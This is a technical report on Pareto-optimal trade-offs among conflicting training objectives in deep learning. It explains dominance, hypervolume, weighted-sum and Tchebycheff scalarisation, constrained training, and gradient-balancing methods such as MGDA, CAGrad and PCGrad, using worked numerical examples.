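# Pareto-optimal trade-offs among conflicting training objectives in deep learning: gradient-based methods and their limits

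## What is a Pareto-optimal trade-off between training objectives?

Multi-objective deep learning trains a neural network on two or more objectives at once, and improving one may worsen another. A trade-off between the objectives is Pareto-optimal when no other setting of the network's parameters improves one objective without worsening another.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on some data, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The gradient of a loss gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The backward pass computes this gradient, working from the network's output back to its first layer. Since a full dataset is usually too large to process at every step, training estimates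 the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data.

With one loss, any two settings of the parameters are comparable, and the lower loss wins. With m objectives the problem is to minimise a vector of losses over one set of parameters:

f(θ) = (f1(θ), f2(θ), …, fm(θ))

A reward enters with a minus sign because training should maximise it. Vectors have no natural order. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) points out that if one network is better at the first task and another is better at the second, we cannot rank them without knowing how much each task matters, which is usually unknown.

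This report considers the problem in three main settings. In multi-task learning, one network with shared parameters performs several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. In fairness research, the objectives include accuracy and a measure of how unequally a model treats groups of people. In language model alignment, separate rewards score qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

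### Dominance and the Pareto front

Two losses of a single parameter θ, f1 = θ² and f2 = (θ − 2)², illustrate most of the definitions. The first is smallest at θ = 0 and the second at θ = 2, so no value of θ minimises both.

| θ | f1 | f2 | Gradient of f1 | Gradient of f2 | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.8 | −3.2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | yes |
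| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 | no |

One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here θ = 1, with losses (1, 1), dominates θ = 3, with losses (9, 1), because they tie on f2 and θ = 1 is better on f1. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution dominates it. Nothing dominates θ = 1, because decreasing θ raises f2 and increasing it raises f1. The same holds for every θ from 0 to 2, while outside that interval a small move towards it lowers both losses. The interval is the Pareto set, the set of all Pareto-optimal parameter settings. Their losses form the Pareto front, here a curve from (0, 4) through (1, 1) to (4, 0). Under smoothness assumptions, the front has one dimension fewer than the number of objectives, so three objectives give a surface.

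Some theorems require only a weaker definition, in which a solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other solution is strictly better on every objective. The two definitions agree for the quadratics above but can differ when a loss has a flat stretch. Suppose f1 were zero for every θ up to 1 and rose after that. Then θ = 0 would have losses (0, 4) and θ = 1 would have losses (0, 1). The solution θ = 1 would dominate θ = 0, but θ = 0 would still be weakly Pareto-optimal because f1 cannot fall below zero. It can therefore be possible to improve a weakly Pareto-optimal model on one objective without making it worse on any other.

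Nobody can check these definitions directly on a neural network, since that would mean comparing one setting with infinitely many others. Practitioners can instead train several models and discard any that another one dominates. In *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning*, Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024) recommend this filter as a routine last step. The remaining models are the best of those trained, but they may still be far from the true front, or optimal only among nearby settings.

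### When objectives really conflict

A front with more than one point exists only if the objectives have no common minimiser, and that depends on the network and the data as well as on the objectives. Akhter and colleagues showed this with physics-informed networks, which learn to fit measurements (the data loss) while satisfying a known equation (the physics loss). For a population-growth equation and a heat equation, noise-free data produced almost no trade-off. The exact solution minimises both losses, and the trained models nearly collapsed to one point. Adding random noise to the data produced a front, and more noise widened it. Too small a network can also create a trade-off that the problem itself does not contain. In a harder fluid-convection problem, a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons showed a stronger conflict than one with ten layers of 100.

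Peitz and Hotegni (2024) note in *Multi-objective Deep Learning* that a large enough network can in principle eliminate the conflict between tasks, so that the Pareto front shrinks to a point. They believe this happened in a well-known experiment by Sener and Koltun, in which one network identifies two overlapping handwritten digits, and Akhter and colleagues reach the same view. If they are right, good results on that benchmark are weak evidence that a method handles trade-offs well.

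### Pareto stationarity and gradient conflict

A computer can test whether a point is Pareto-stationary using the objectives' gradients at that point. The point is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, equals zero. At θ = 1 the gradients are 2 and −2, and their equal-weight average is zero. At θ = 0.4 they are 0.8 and −3.2, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel them. At θ = 3 they are 6 and 2. Both are positive, so no weighted average is zero, and a small step to the left reduces both losses.

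For differentiable losses, every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but a stationary point need not be optimal. Stationarity does guarantee optimality if all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, like the two quadratics) and all the weights are positive (Chen, Lin and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*). The losses of deep networks are not convex, and even a local maximum of one loss is then Pareto-stationary, because that loss has a zero gradient there and putting all the weight on it makes the weighted sum of gradients zero.

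Gradient conflict is a different and much milder condition. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. Later work follows this definition from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). *Recon* (2023) explains the reason for the definition. A step of small size α against the gradient g1 changes the second loss by about −α g1·g2, which is an increase when the inner product is negative. At θ = 1, a step of size 0.1 on f1 alone moves θ to 0.8. The formula predicts that f2 rises by 0.4, and it actually rises by 0.44, from 1 to 1.44.

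With a single parameter, conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so every point of conflict is also Pareto stationary. With two or more parameters, a step can lower both losses even where their gradients conflict. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) conflict, but a small step in the direction (−0.5, −1) lowers both losses. Comparing gradients at one point also doesn't settle whether the objectives conflict overall. At θ = 3 the two gradients agree although the losses have different minimisers, and gradients can also conflict on the way to a minimum that both losses share. These cases show that comparing gradients to find out whether objectives conflict, as Akhter and colleagues suggest, can mislead.

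Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients is not harmful on its own, because following the average gradient downhill still reduces the average loss. In their view, it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) measured the share of gradient pairs that conflicted in each epoch, or pass through the training data, and found that this share did not correlate well with model performance.

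### Preference vectors and the ideal point

A front usually holds many solutions, so someone has to choose among them. A preference vector expresses the choice as non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as (0.75, 0.25) for a user who cares three times as much about the first objective as about the second. Which solution this selects depends on how a method uses the numbers. In the running example, minimizing the weighted sum of the losses with these weights gives θ = 0.5 and losses of (0.25, 2.25). Minimizing the larger of the two weighted losses instead gives θ ≈ 0.73 and losses of about (0.54, 1.61). Both points are Pareto-optimal, and the user has no obvious way to know which one matches caring "three times as much" about the first objective.

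Several methods measure losses relative to the ideal point, the vector of the best values each objective can reach on its own. In the example, the ideal point is (0, 0), which no θ attains. The nadir point is the vector of each objective's worst value on the Pareto front, which is (4, 4) in the example.

### Measuring a set of models: hypervolume

To compare two methods that each return several models, we need a score for a whole set of models. The usual score is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, bounded by a reference point chosen to be worse than the solutions of interest. With two losses, hypervolume is an area. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, trace it back to a measure that its inventors called the "size of the space covered".

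With the reference point (4, 4), the single solution (1, 1) dominates a square with sides of 3, so its hypervolume is 9. Suppose we add θ = 0.4, with losses (0.16, 2.56). Its rectangle measures 3.84 by 1.44, an area of about 5.53, but 4.32 of that lies inside the first square. The new solution therefore adds the remaining 1.21, which raises the total to about 10.21, whereas a dominated solution would not have raised it.

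If one set of solutions dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, only indicators based on hypervolume have this property in its strict form. Hypervolume is quick to compute for two or three objectives, but no efficient algorithm is known for calculating it exactly for an arbitrary number of objectives.

A more practical weakness is that the evaluator has to choose the reference point. Moving it to (2, 2) puts the solution (0.16, 2.56) outside the permitted region, so that solution adds nothing to the score. The choice can also reverse rankings. With the reference point at (4, 4), the balanced solution (1, 1) scores 9 and the extremes (0, 4) and (4, 0) together score 0, but with the point at (10, 10), the balanced solution scores 81 and the extremes score 84. *Dominance Move* (2017) contains a similar case, in which one set leads another by 44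 to 40 with the reference point at (11, 9) but trails by 48 to 49 with the point at (10, 11).

A common convention is to place the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) adds a tenth of each objective's range to the nadir point, which gives (4.4, 4.4) in the example. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) treats the choice as a matter of preference and advises a distant point for users who value extreme solutions. A hypervolume means little without its reference point, and hypervolumes computed with different reference points are not comparable.

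### Measuring one multi-task model: Δm

Multi-task learning usually ends with a single model, and its tasks have incompatible units: a percentage of correctly labelled pixels for one, an angle of error for another. The average relative drop, Δm, gets around this by comparing the model with separate networks that each learn one task. For T tasks,

Δm = (100 / T) × Σ sᵢ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ) / Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is the single-task network's score on task i, Mᵢ is the multi-task model's score, and sᵢ is +1 if a higher score is better and −1 if a lower one is. Lower values of Δm are better, and a negative value means that the shared model beats the separate ones on average.

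In *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks* (2019), one network trained jointly on five vision tasks performed worse than its single-task counterparts by 2.9% on edge detection, 7.3% on segmenting objects, 5.3% on segmenting body parts, 14.4% on estimating surface orientation and 3.2% on finding the most salient region. The mean shortfall, 6.62%, does not show that surface orientation alone accounts for more than two fifths of the total.

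The formula printed in that paper makes a drop negative, but its tables list drops as positive numbers. The definition above follows the tables. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) keeps the formula's sign, so higher is better. Since a poorly trained baseline makes any multi-task model look good, the survey rightly requires fully trained single-task baselines and a search over training settings for every model.

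### Why not evolve the networks?

Outside deep learning, evolutionary algorithms are a popular way to approximate a Pareto front. Such an algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines pairs of them, randomly perturbs the results, and keeps the solutions that are non-dominated and well spread. One run approximates the whole front without using gradients.

When an evolutionary algorithm trains a neural network, each candidate is a complete set of parameters, and the algorithm has to evaluate every candidate in each generation. Random changes explore a space of millions of dimensions very slowly, and Peitz and Hotegni call the random combination of two parents "close-to-hopeless" at that size. Akhter and colleagues tested NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, on their population-growth problem, whose basic network has only about 200 parameters. Two gradient-based methods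 found better fronts even with this small network, and NSGA-II's results became drastically worse as the network grew.

Recent results show that evolution can train at least some large networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the parameters of pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of just 30. On an arithmetic puzzle, their largest model reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement-learning run. Training from scratch took far larger populations. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,048,576 members to train a small language model.

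However, both groups optimised a single objective, and their populations consisted of random perturbations of one central network. Each update moves the centre by an average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores, which estimates a gradient without a backward pass. Such a population does not spread out along a front. Covering several trade-offs would require several centres, so the results do not support the older idea of evolving a whole front of large networks in one run.

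### Where the gradient methods came from, and what they return

The gradient-based alternative comes from numerical optimisation. *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (Fliege and Svaiter, 2000) extended gradient descent to several objectives without requiring weights or a ranking, and proved convergence to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for Pareto optimality. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) gave a constructive way to find a direction that improves all objectives at once. The method first appeared in a 2009 research report, and the name MGDA comes from this work. Sener and Koltun applied the algorithm to deep multi-task learning in 2018, with experiments on 2 to 40 tasks. They had to handle gradients with millions of entries and a separate backward pass for each task.

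Chen and colleagues sort the later methods by what they return. Some return one model that should serve all objectives reasonably well; in the running example, that might be θ = 1. These methods adjust the influence of each objective during training, based on either the loss values (loss balancing) or the separate gradients (gradient balancing). Others return a finite set of models, such as θ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, from which a user picks. A third group learns a continuous set, using one network or a compact family of networks to produce a suitable model for any preference vector. Peitz and Hotegni instead classify methods mainly by whether someone decides on the trade-off before or after the optimisation. Finite and continuous sets then belong together, since in both cases the decision comes after the optimisation.

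For the two quadratics, a simple formula gives the continuous Pareto set. If the preference vector (α1, α2) gives the weights in a weighted sum, the solution is θ = 2α2, and each point in the Pareto set corresponds to exactly one preference. Deep networks have no such formula, so the mapping from preferences to parameters must be learned during training.

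## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum of losses reach?

The simplest way to train on several losses is to add them with fixed weights and minimise the total, α1 f1(θ) + … + αm fm(θ). The total is a single loss, so an ordinary training loop can minimise it. For the two quadratics, varying the weights produced the whole Pareto set, but some other problems have Pareto-optimal solutions that no weights produce.

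If all the weights are positive, any minimiser of the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. A solution that dominated it would be at least as good on every loss and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be lower, which is impossible at a minimum. If some weight is zero, the minimiser may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, because another solution could improve the loss with zero weight without changing the sum. This proof applies only to a global minimum. Gradient descent on a deep network can be guaranteed to find only a stationary point of the sum, which is Pareto-stationary.

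### Fronts with a dent

Varying the weights in a weighted sum of two losses reaches only the convex part of the Pareto front, where no straight segment between two attainable points passes below the front. If we plot one loss against the other, all loss pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Lowering the sum moves the line towards the lower left until it touches the last attainable point, which is the minimiser. No attainable point then lies below the line. A point in a dent of the front can't be a minimiser for any weights, because every downward-sloping line through it has attainable points below it. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gave the classic account of this limit.

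A weighted sum of losses can miss some Pareto-optimal models, as an example with three attainable models shows. Model A has losses (0, 1), B has (0.6, 0.6) and C has (1, 0). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sum is 1 − w for A, w for C and always 0.6 for B. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so A or C always has a lower sum than B, and a user who wants a balanced model can't find it by tuning the weights. If B's losses were (0.4, 0.4), it would have the lowest sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

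*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a continuous example with the losses cos x and sin x for x between 0 and π/2. The front is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and every x is Pareto-optimal. Minimising cos x + c sin x gives x = π/2 if c is below 1 and x = 0 if c is above 1. The two endpoints tie at c = 1. A sweep over a hundred weights would therefore return only two different models. The midpoint x = π/4 is a stationary point of the sum at c = 1, but it is a maximum, so gradient descent moves away from it.

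Convex losses on a convex set of parameters rule out such dents. Convexity is not strictly necessary, since the shape of the front depends on which loss vectors are attainable and not on how the parameters produce them. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses this fact. If a one-to-one change of variables makes every loss strongly convex (curved upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl), the weighted sum has a unique minimiser for each choice of weights, and varying the weights reaches the entire front. A later section covers theory and experiments on whether neural networks have fronts of this kind.

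### Weights depend on units

Even on a convex front, the effect of a weight depends on the scale of its loss. Equal weights on the two quadratics give θ = 1. Multiplying f1 by 10, as a change of units might, does not change the Pareto set, but equal weights now give θ = 2/11 ≈ 0.18. Returning to θ = 1 requires weights of 1/11 and 10/11. Ramirez and colleagues add that weights rarely transfer between tasks or architectures, for much the same reason.

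Rescaling a loss also changes which models a sweep over weights finds. With f1 multiplied by 10, the evenly spaced weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on f2 give θ ≈ 0, 0.06, 0.18, 0.46 and 2, so four of the five models lie in less than a quarter of the Pareto set. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues measure how far the loss vector moves along the front as the weight changes, then choose weights that divide the front into pieces of equal length. Where no formula gives that length, their algorithm estimates it from the models trained so far and uses the estimate to pick new weights. The length depends on the units of the losses, however, so even spacing still depends on how the losses are scaled.

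A common remedy is to normalise each loss by its range, but the minimum and maximum are rarely known before training. In its multi-task experiments, *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses zero as the minimum and each task's training loss after two epochs as the maximum. This is workable, but it makes the trade-off depend on how fast each task learns at the start.

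### Minimising the worst weighted loss

The Tchebycheff function replaces the sum with a maximum:

g(θ) = max over i of αᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − zᵢ*)

Here z* is the ideal point, or a point slightly below it. In the three-model example, z* is (0, 0). With equal weights, A and C each score 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so B is chosen because it has the lowest score. The same is true for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. Points with equal scores now form right-angled corners instead of the straight lines of the weighted sum, so the lowest score can fall on a point inside a dent in the front.

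Chen and colleagues restate a 1983 theorem that a solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if it minimises the Tchebycheff function for some preference vector. The proof is short if z* lies strictly below every attainable loss. At a weakly Pareto-optimal solution, weights proportional to 1/(fᵢ − zᵢ*) make all the terms equal. Reducing the largest term would then require reducing every loss, which is impossible because the solution is weakly Pareto-optimal. Conversely, a solution that is strictly better on every loss has a smaller largest term, so a minimiser must be weakly Pareto-optimal.

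A weakly Pareto-optimal model can still be dominated. Suppose we add a model D with losses (0.6, 0.5). It dominates B, but with equal weights both score 0.3, since only the larger loss counts. If the minimiser is unique, it is fully Pareto-optimal.

Under mild conditions, all the weighted terms are equal at the optimum, so the preference vector has a clearer meaning than in a weighted sum. Weights of (0.75, 0.25) specify a solution whose first loss exceeds its ideal value by a third as much as the second does. The section on training several models covers other methods for reaching an exact ratio. The solution still depends on the scale of the losses. For the two quadratics, equal weights give θ = 1, but multiplying f1 by 10 changes this to θ ≈ 0.48.

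### Smoothing the maximum

Training on the maximum is slow. At each step only the largest weighted loss supplies a gradient, and reducing that loss may raise another until it becomes the largest. On the two quadratics with equal weights, gradient descent from θ = 1.1 with a step size of 0.2 moves to 0.88, then back to 1.104. It ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 1.11 instead of settling at 1. Smaller steps shrink the oscillation but also slow training. For convex losses, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε for a smooth function.

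Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

g_μ(θ) = μ log Σ exp(αᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − zᵢ*) / μ)

The exponential makes the largest term dominate the sum, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. The value exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m, or about 0.07 for two losses and μ = 0.1. Every loss now contributes to the gradient, and those with larger weighted values contribute more. The smoothing restores the 1/ε rate for convex losses. It also breaks the tie between B and D, because with positive weights every minimiser of the smooth function is Pareto-optimal.

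The parameter μ controls how much of the dent remains reachable. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the two limits: the function approaches the Tchebycheff maximum as μ goes to zero and the weighted sum as μ grows. The three models show the change, here with equal weights:

| Model | Losses | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | Smooth, μ = 0.1 | Smooth, μ = 1 |
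|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.974 |
| B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.369 | 0.993 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.974 |

At μ = 1, the smooth function, like the weighted sum, cannot select B under any preference vector. Lin and colleagues prove that if the front is sufficiently smooth, every Pareto-optimal solution is reachable when μ is below some threshold. That threshold depends on the shape of the front, which is unknown before training. In their tests, no single μ was best on all five engineering design problems. On the rocket injector problem, μ = 1 did worse than the unsmoothed maximum.

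In their experiments, the weighted sum performed worse when the front was concave. They trained a small network to output a solution for any preference vector, then measured the gap between the hypervolume of its solutions and that of the true front. On three synthetic problems with concave fronts, the gap was 0.17 to 0.25 with the weighted sum and at most 0.012 with the smooth function. On three problems with convex fronts, the weighted sum's gap was 0.014 to 0.094.

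They also trained single models on NYUv2, a set of indoor images with three tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating surface orientation. On Δm, where lower is again better, the smooth Tchebycheff function scored −8.5, the unsmoothed version +5.7 and equal weights −0.9. The gap between the smooth and unsmoothed versions is good evidence that smoothing helps training. The comparison with equal weights is weaker evidence about which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach, because nobody tuned those weights.

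*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take a preference vector as input, reports that the smooth function gave the most robust hypervolume on highly non-convex fronts. But the function is harder to use in reinforcement learning because it needs an ideal point, which the environment does not readily supply. The experiments therefore used an estimate that changed during training.

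### Bounds instead of weights

Another option is to minimise one loss subject to upper bounds on the others. In the three-model example, the constraint f2 ≤ 0.7 rules out A, and B has a lower f1 than C, so B is the solution. This method can reach any Pareto-optimal solution, whether or not the front has a dent, because we can set the bounds to that solution's own losses. Each bound also has the same units as the loss it limits, so a user can state it directly.

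Gradient methods usually handle a bound through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adapts during training. For the constraint f2 ≤ ε, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = f1(θ) + λ (f2(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Training lowers L by changing θ and raises it by changing λ. The multiplier λ grows while the constrained loss is above its bound and shrinks while the loss is below it, but never falls below zero. For the quadratics with f2 ≤ 0.25, the solution is θ = 1.5, where the gradients are 3 and −1, so λ = 3 balances them. Fixed weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same point. On a convex problem, then, adjusting λ during training gives the weights that correspond to the bound.

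This equivalence fails in a dent. For the quarter circle with sin x ≤ ε, the solution x = arcsin ε has a valid multiplier λ, but minimising the weighted sum with λ fixed at that value gives an endpoint instead. Plain updates of x and λ do not converge on this problem either. Ramirez and colleagues solved it by adding damping, which made the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated past ones. With damping, they recovered the correct x for all eight values of ε they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

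Ramirez and colleagues also compared tuning effort on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. Each constrained run took about 5% longer. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a suitable weight, so the result shows how hard it is to find one, not whether a weighted sum can reach the target.

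Bounds suit requirements that someone can state in advance. If no model can satisfy a bound, the multiplier may keep growing. A model that meets a bound on the training data may also violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues themselves consider weights or a multi-objective formulation more appropriate for preferences without a clear threshold.

### Reinforcement learning with random choices

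Suppose a user can toss a fair coin to choose between A and C each time a model is needed. The expected losses are then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B. Randomising has therefore removed the non-convex part of the front where B lay, and there is no longer a reason to reach B.

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. With several rewards, the value is a vector. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of attainable value vectors is convex if the states and actions are finite and the policies include every stochastic one, meaning every rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Every Pareto-optimal value vector therefore maximises some weighted sum of the rewards. Researchers had long believed that the set was irregular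 and that a weighted sum could not fully explore it.

One of their two proofs uses the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. These shares obey linear equations, so the average of two policies' shares also belongs to some policy. Values are linear in the shares, so the average of two attainable value vectors is also attainable.

Some trade-offs maximize a weighted sum of rewards, but no choice of weights singles them out. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for tasks of fixed length, the attainable values form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. In the paper's example, one action earns rewards (0.2, 0.8) and another earns (0.8, 0.2), and mixing them gives every point on the segment between them. With equal weights, all of these points have the same weighted sum, and with any other weights, one endpoint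 is best. An algorithm with equal weights may therefore return any mixture, and a tiny error in the weights makes it return an endpoint.

Lu and colleagues curve the flat faces by adding a strongly concave term to the rewards, such as the entropy of the policy, which is higher when its choices are more random. Each weight vector then has one solution, which changes smoothly with the weights. However, the added term changes the problem, and in a simulated hopping robot too large a term lowered the final performance. Jiang and colleagues also get one solution per weight vector by penalizing departures from a reference policy, as is common in language model alignment. The Tchebycheff function can select individual points on a flat face without altering the rewards. In the two-action example, a weight of w on the first reward selects the mixture whose first reward is about 0.2 + 0.6w. *A Single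 Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves for the smooth version of this function that, on any convex polytope, each positive preference vector selects exactly one value vector and that together these value vectors make up the front.

The convexity result can fail for a smaller class of policies. If policies must be deterministic, a user cannot mix A and C, so B is again Pareto-optimal and no weighted sum can reach it. Qiu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies here. A neural network of fixed size also represents only some of the stochastic policies, so the theorem does not guarantee that the values the network can attain form a convex set.

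## How can conflicting gradients be combined into one update?

A weighted sum keeps its weights fixed throughout training. Gradient balancing instead computes the gradients g₁, …, gₘ of the m losses separately and chooses how to combine them at every step. The parameters then move from θ to θ − ηd, where d is the combined update and η is the step size. For a small step, loss i falls by about η gᵢ·d. The inner product gᵢ·d is therefore objective i's gain, and a negative gain means the loss rises.

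Suppose the gradients of two losses are g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−4, 2). Their inner product is −4, so they conflict, and g2 is about 4.5 times as long as g1. Their average, (−1.5, 1), has an inner product of −1.5 with g1 and 8 with g2, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the parameters lowers loss 2 quickly but raises loss 1. Using (1, 3) instead would lower both losses despite the conflict, since its inner products with g1 and g2 are 1 and 2.

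In *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Quinton and Rey (2024) treat gradient-balancing methods as one algorithm with interchangeable rules for turning the gradients into an update. All the rules below return a combination λ1 g1 + … + λm gm and differ only in how they choose the weights λ.

### Maximising the smallest gain

MGDA steps along the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. This rule follows from the aim of making the smallest gain as large as possible:

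maximise over d: (min over i of gᵢ·d) − ½‖d‖²

The second term limits the length of d. Without it, doubling an update with positive gains would double those gains, and the problem would have no solution.

Let w be non-negative weights that sum to one, and let g(w) be the weighted average of the gradients. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so we can replace the minimum over i with the minimum over w of g(w)·d. The expression is now linear in w and concave in d, which allows us to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For fixed w, the best update is d = g(w), and it gives the value ½‖g(w)‖². What remains is the minimum-norm problem:

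minimise over w: ½‖w1 g1 + … + wm gm‖²

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) limits the length of d to at most 1 instead of penalizing it, and arrives at the same direction.

For two gradients, Sener and Koltun give the weight on g1 in closed form as (g2 − g1)·g2 / ‖g1 − g2‖², clipped to the range 0 to 1. In the example, the weight is 24/29, the update is (4/29, 10/29), or about (0.14, 0.34), and both gains are 0.14. With more gradients, their algorithm repeatedly finds the gradient with the smallest inner product with the current average and shifts weight towards it, using the two-gradient formula to set the amount. The search needs only the inner products between gradients, so the size of the search problem depends on the number of tasks, not the number of parameters.

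The shortest weighted average, d, is either zero or a direction that improves every objective. If d is not zero, moving a small fraction t of the way from d towards any gradient gᵢ gives another weighted average, whose squared length is ‖d‖² + 2t d·(gᵢ − d) plus a term of order t². No weighted average is shorter than d, so d·(gᵢ − d) can't be negative. So gᵢ·d ≥ ‖d‖² > 0, and every objective has a positive gain. If d is zero, the point is Pareto-stationary by definition, and no direction improves every objective to first order.

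By the same argument, every objective with a positive weight has a gain of exactly ‖d‖², which explains the two equal gains of 0.14.

### MGDA's bias towards small gradients

Equal gains favour the objective with the smallest gradient, because the largest gain that an update of a given length can achieve for an objective is proportional to the length of that objective's gradient. MGDA's update achieves 37% of this maximum for objective 1 but only 8% for objective 2, because it is almost perpendicular to g2.

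Each gradient is one of the weighted averages, so d is never longer than the shortest gradient. One small gradient can therefore slow progress on all the objectives. Dividing loss 1 by 10, which is only a change of units, turns g1 into (0.1, 0) and shortens the update from 0.37 to 0.04.

Quinton and Rey illustrate the extreme case with the losses x1² and x2². Their gradients never conflict, and the only Pareto-optimal point is the origin. At (0.1, 5), the gradients are (0.2, 0) and (0, 10), and MGDA's update is about (0.2, 0.004). MGDA therefore reduces x1 to zero while x2 barely changes. The first gradient is then zero, so training stops with the second loss still close to 25.

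The bias also appears in trained networks. On the NYUv2 indoor images, Liu and colleagues found that MGDA's average error in surface orientation was 24.88 degrees, slightly better than the 25.01 degrees of a network trained only on that task. But on object labelling, MGDA scored 30.47 for how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, compared with 38.30 for a network trained only on labelling and 39.29 for equal weights. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, attribute this pattern to the small-gradient bias.

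Quinton and Rey provide a harsher test by treating the loss on each training image as a separate objective. They trained small image classifiers on 1,024 images in minibatches of 32 and tuned the learning rate for every method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, MGDA reached 32.9% test accuracy and ordinary averaging reached 47.7%. They explain that MGDA's update is close to zero whenever any single gradient is. An image that the network already classifies confidently has such a gradient, so it can stall learning on the other 31 images in its minibatch.

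### Staying near the average

CAGrad, the method of Liu and colleagues, also maximises the smallest gain, but it searches only near the average gradient g0:

maximise over d: min over i of gᵢ·d, subject to ‖d − g0‖ ≤ c‖g0‖

The solution is d = g0 + c‖g0‖ g(w)/‖g(w)‖, where w minimises g(w)·g0 + c‖g0‖ ‖g(w)‖. When c = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows, the update direction approaches MGDA's. Liu and colleagues keep c below 1 so that training converges to a stationary point of the average loss.

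This limit can prevent CAGrad from finding an update that improves every objective. With c = 0.4, the update in the example is about (−0.78, 1), which gives objective 1 a gain of −0.78. The harm is about half as large as with the plain average, but it remains until c reaches about 0.83. The choice of c also affected results on NYUv2, where the average relative drop Δm fell from 1.55 at c = 0.2 to −2.29 at c = 0.8. Liu and colleagues selected c by training loss and chose 0.4, which gave a Δm of 0.20.

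### Removing the conflicting component

PCGrad, from Yu and colleagues, corrects each gradient before adding them. It starts with a copy ĝᵢ of each gradient and compares it with the other gradients in random order. If ĝᵢ·gⱼ is negative, it applies

ĝᵢ ← ĝᵢ − (ĝᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

This removes the component of ĝᵢ that opposes gⱼ and leaves the two perpendicular. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. (The survey by Chen and colleagues prints ‖gᵢ‖² in the denominator, which would not make the vectors perpendicular.)

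In the example, g1 becomes (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−4, 2) = (0.2, 0.4), and g2 becomes (0, 2). Their sum is (0.2, 2.4), which gives gains of 0.2 for objective 1 and 4.0 for objective 2. With PCGrad, the update no longer harms objective 1, but objective 2 still gains twenty times as much because g2 remains long after the projection.

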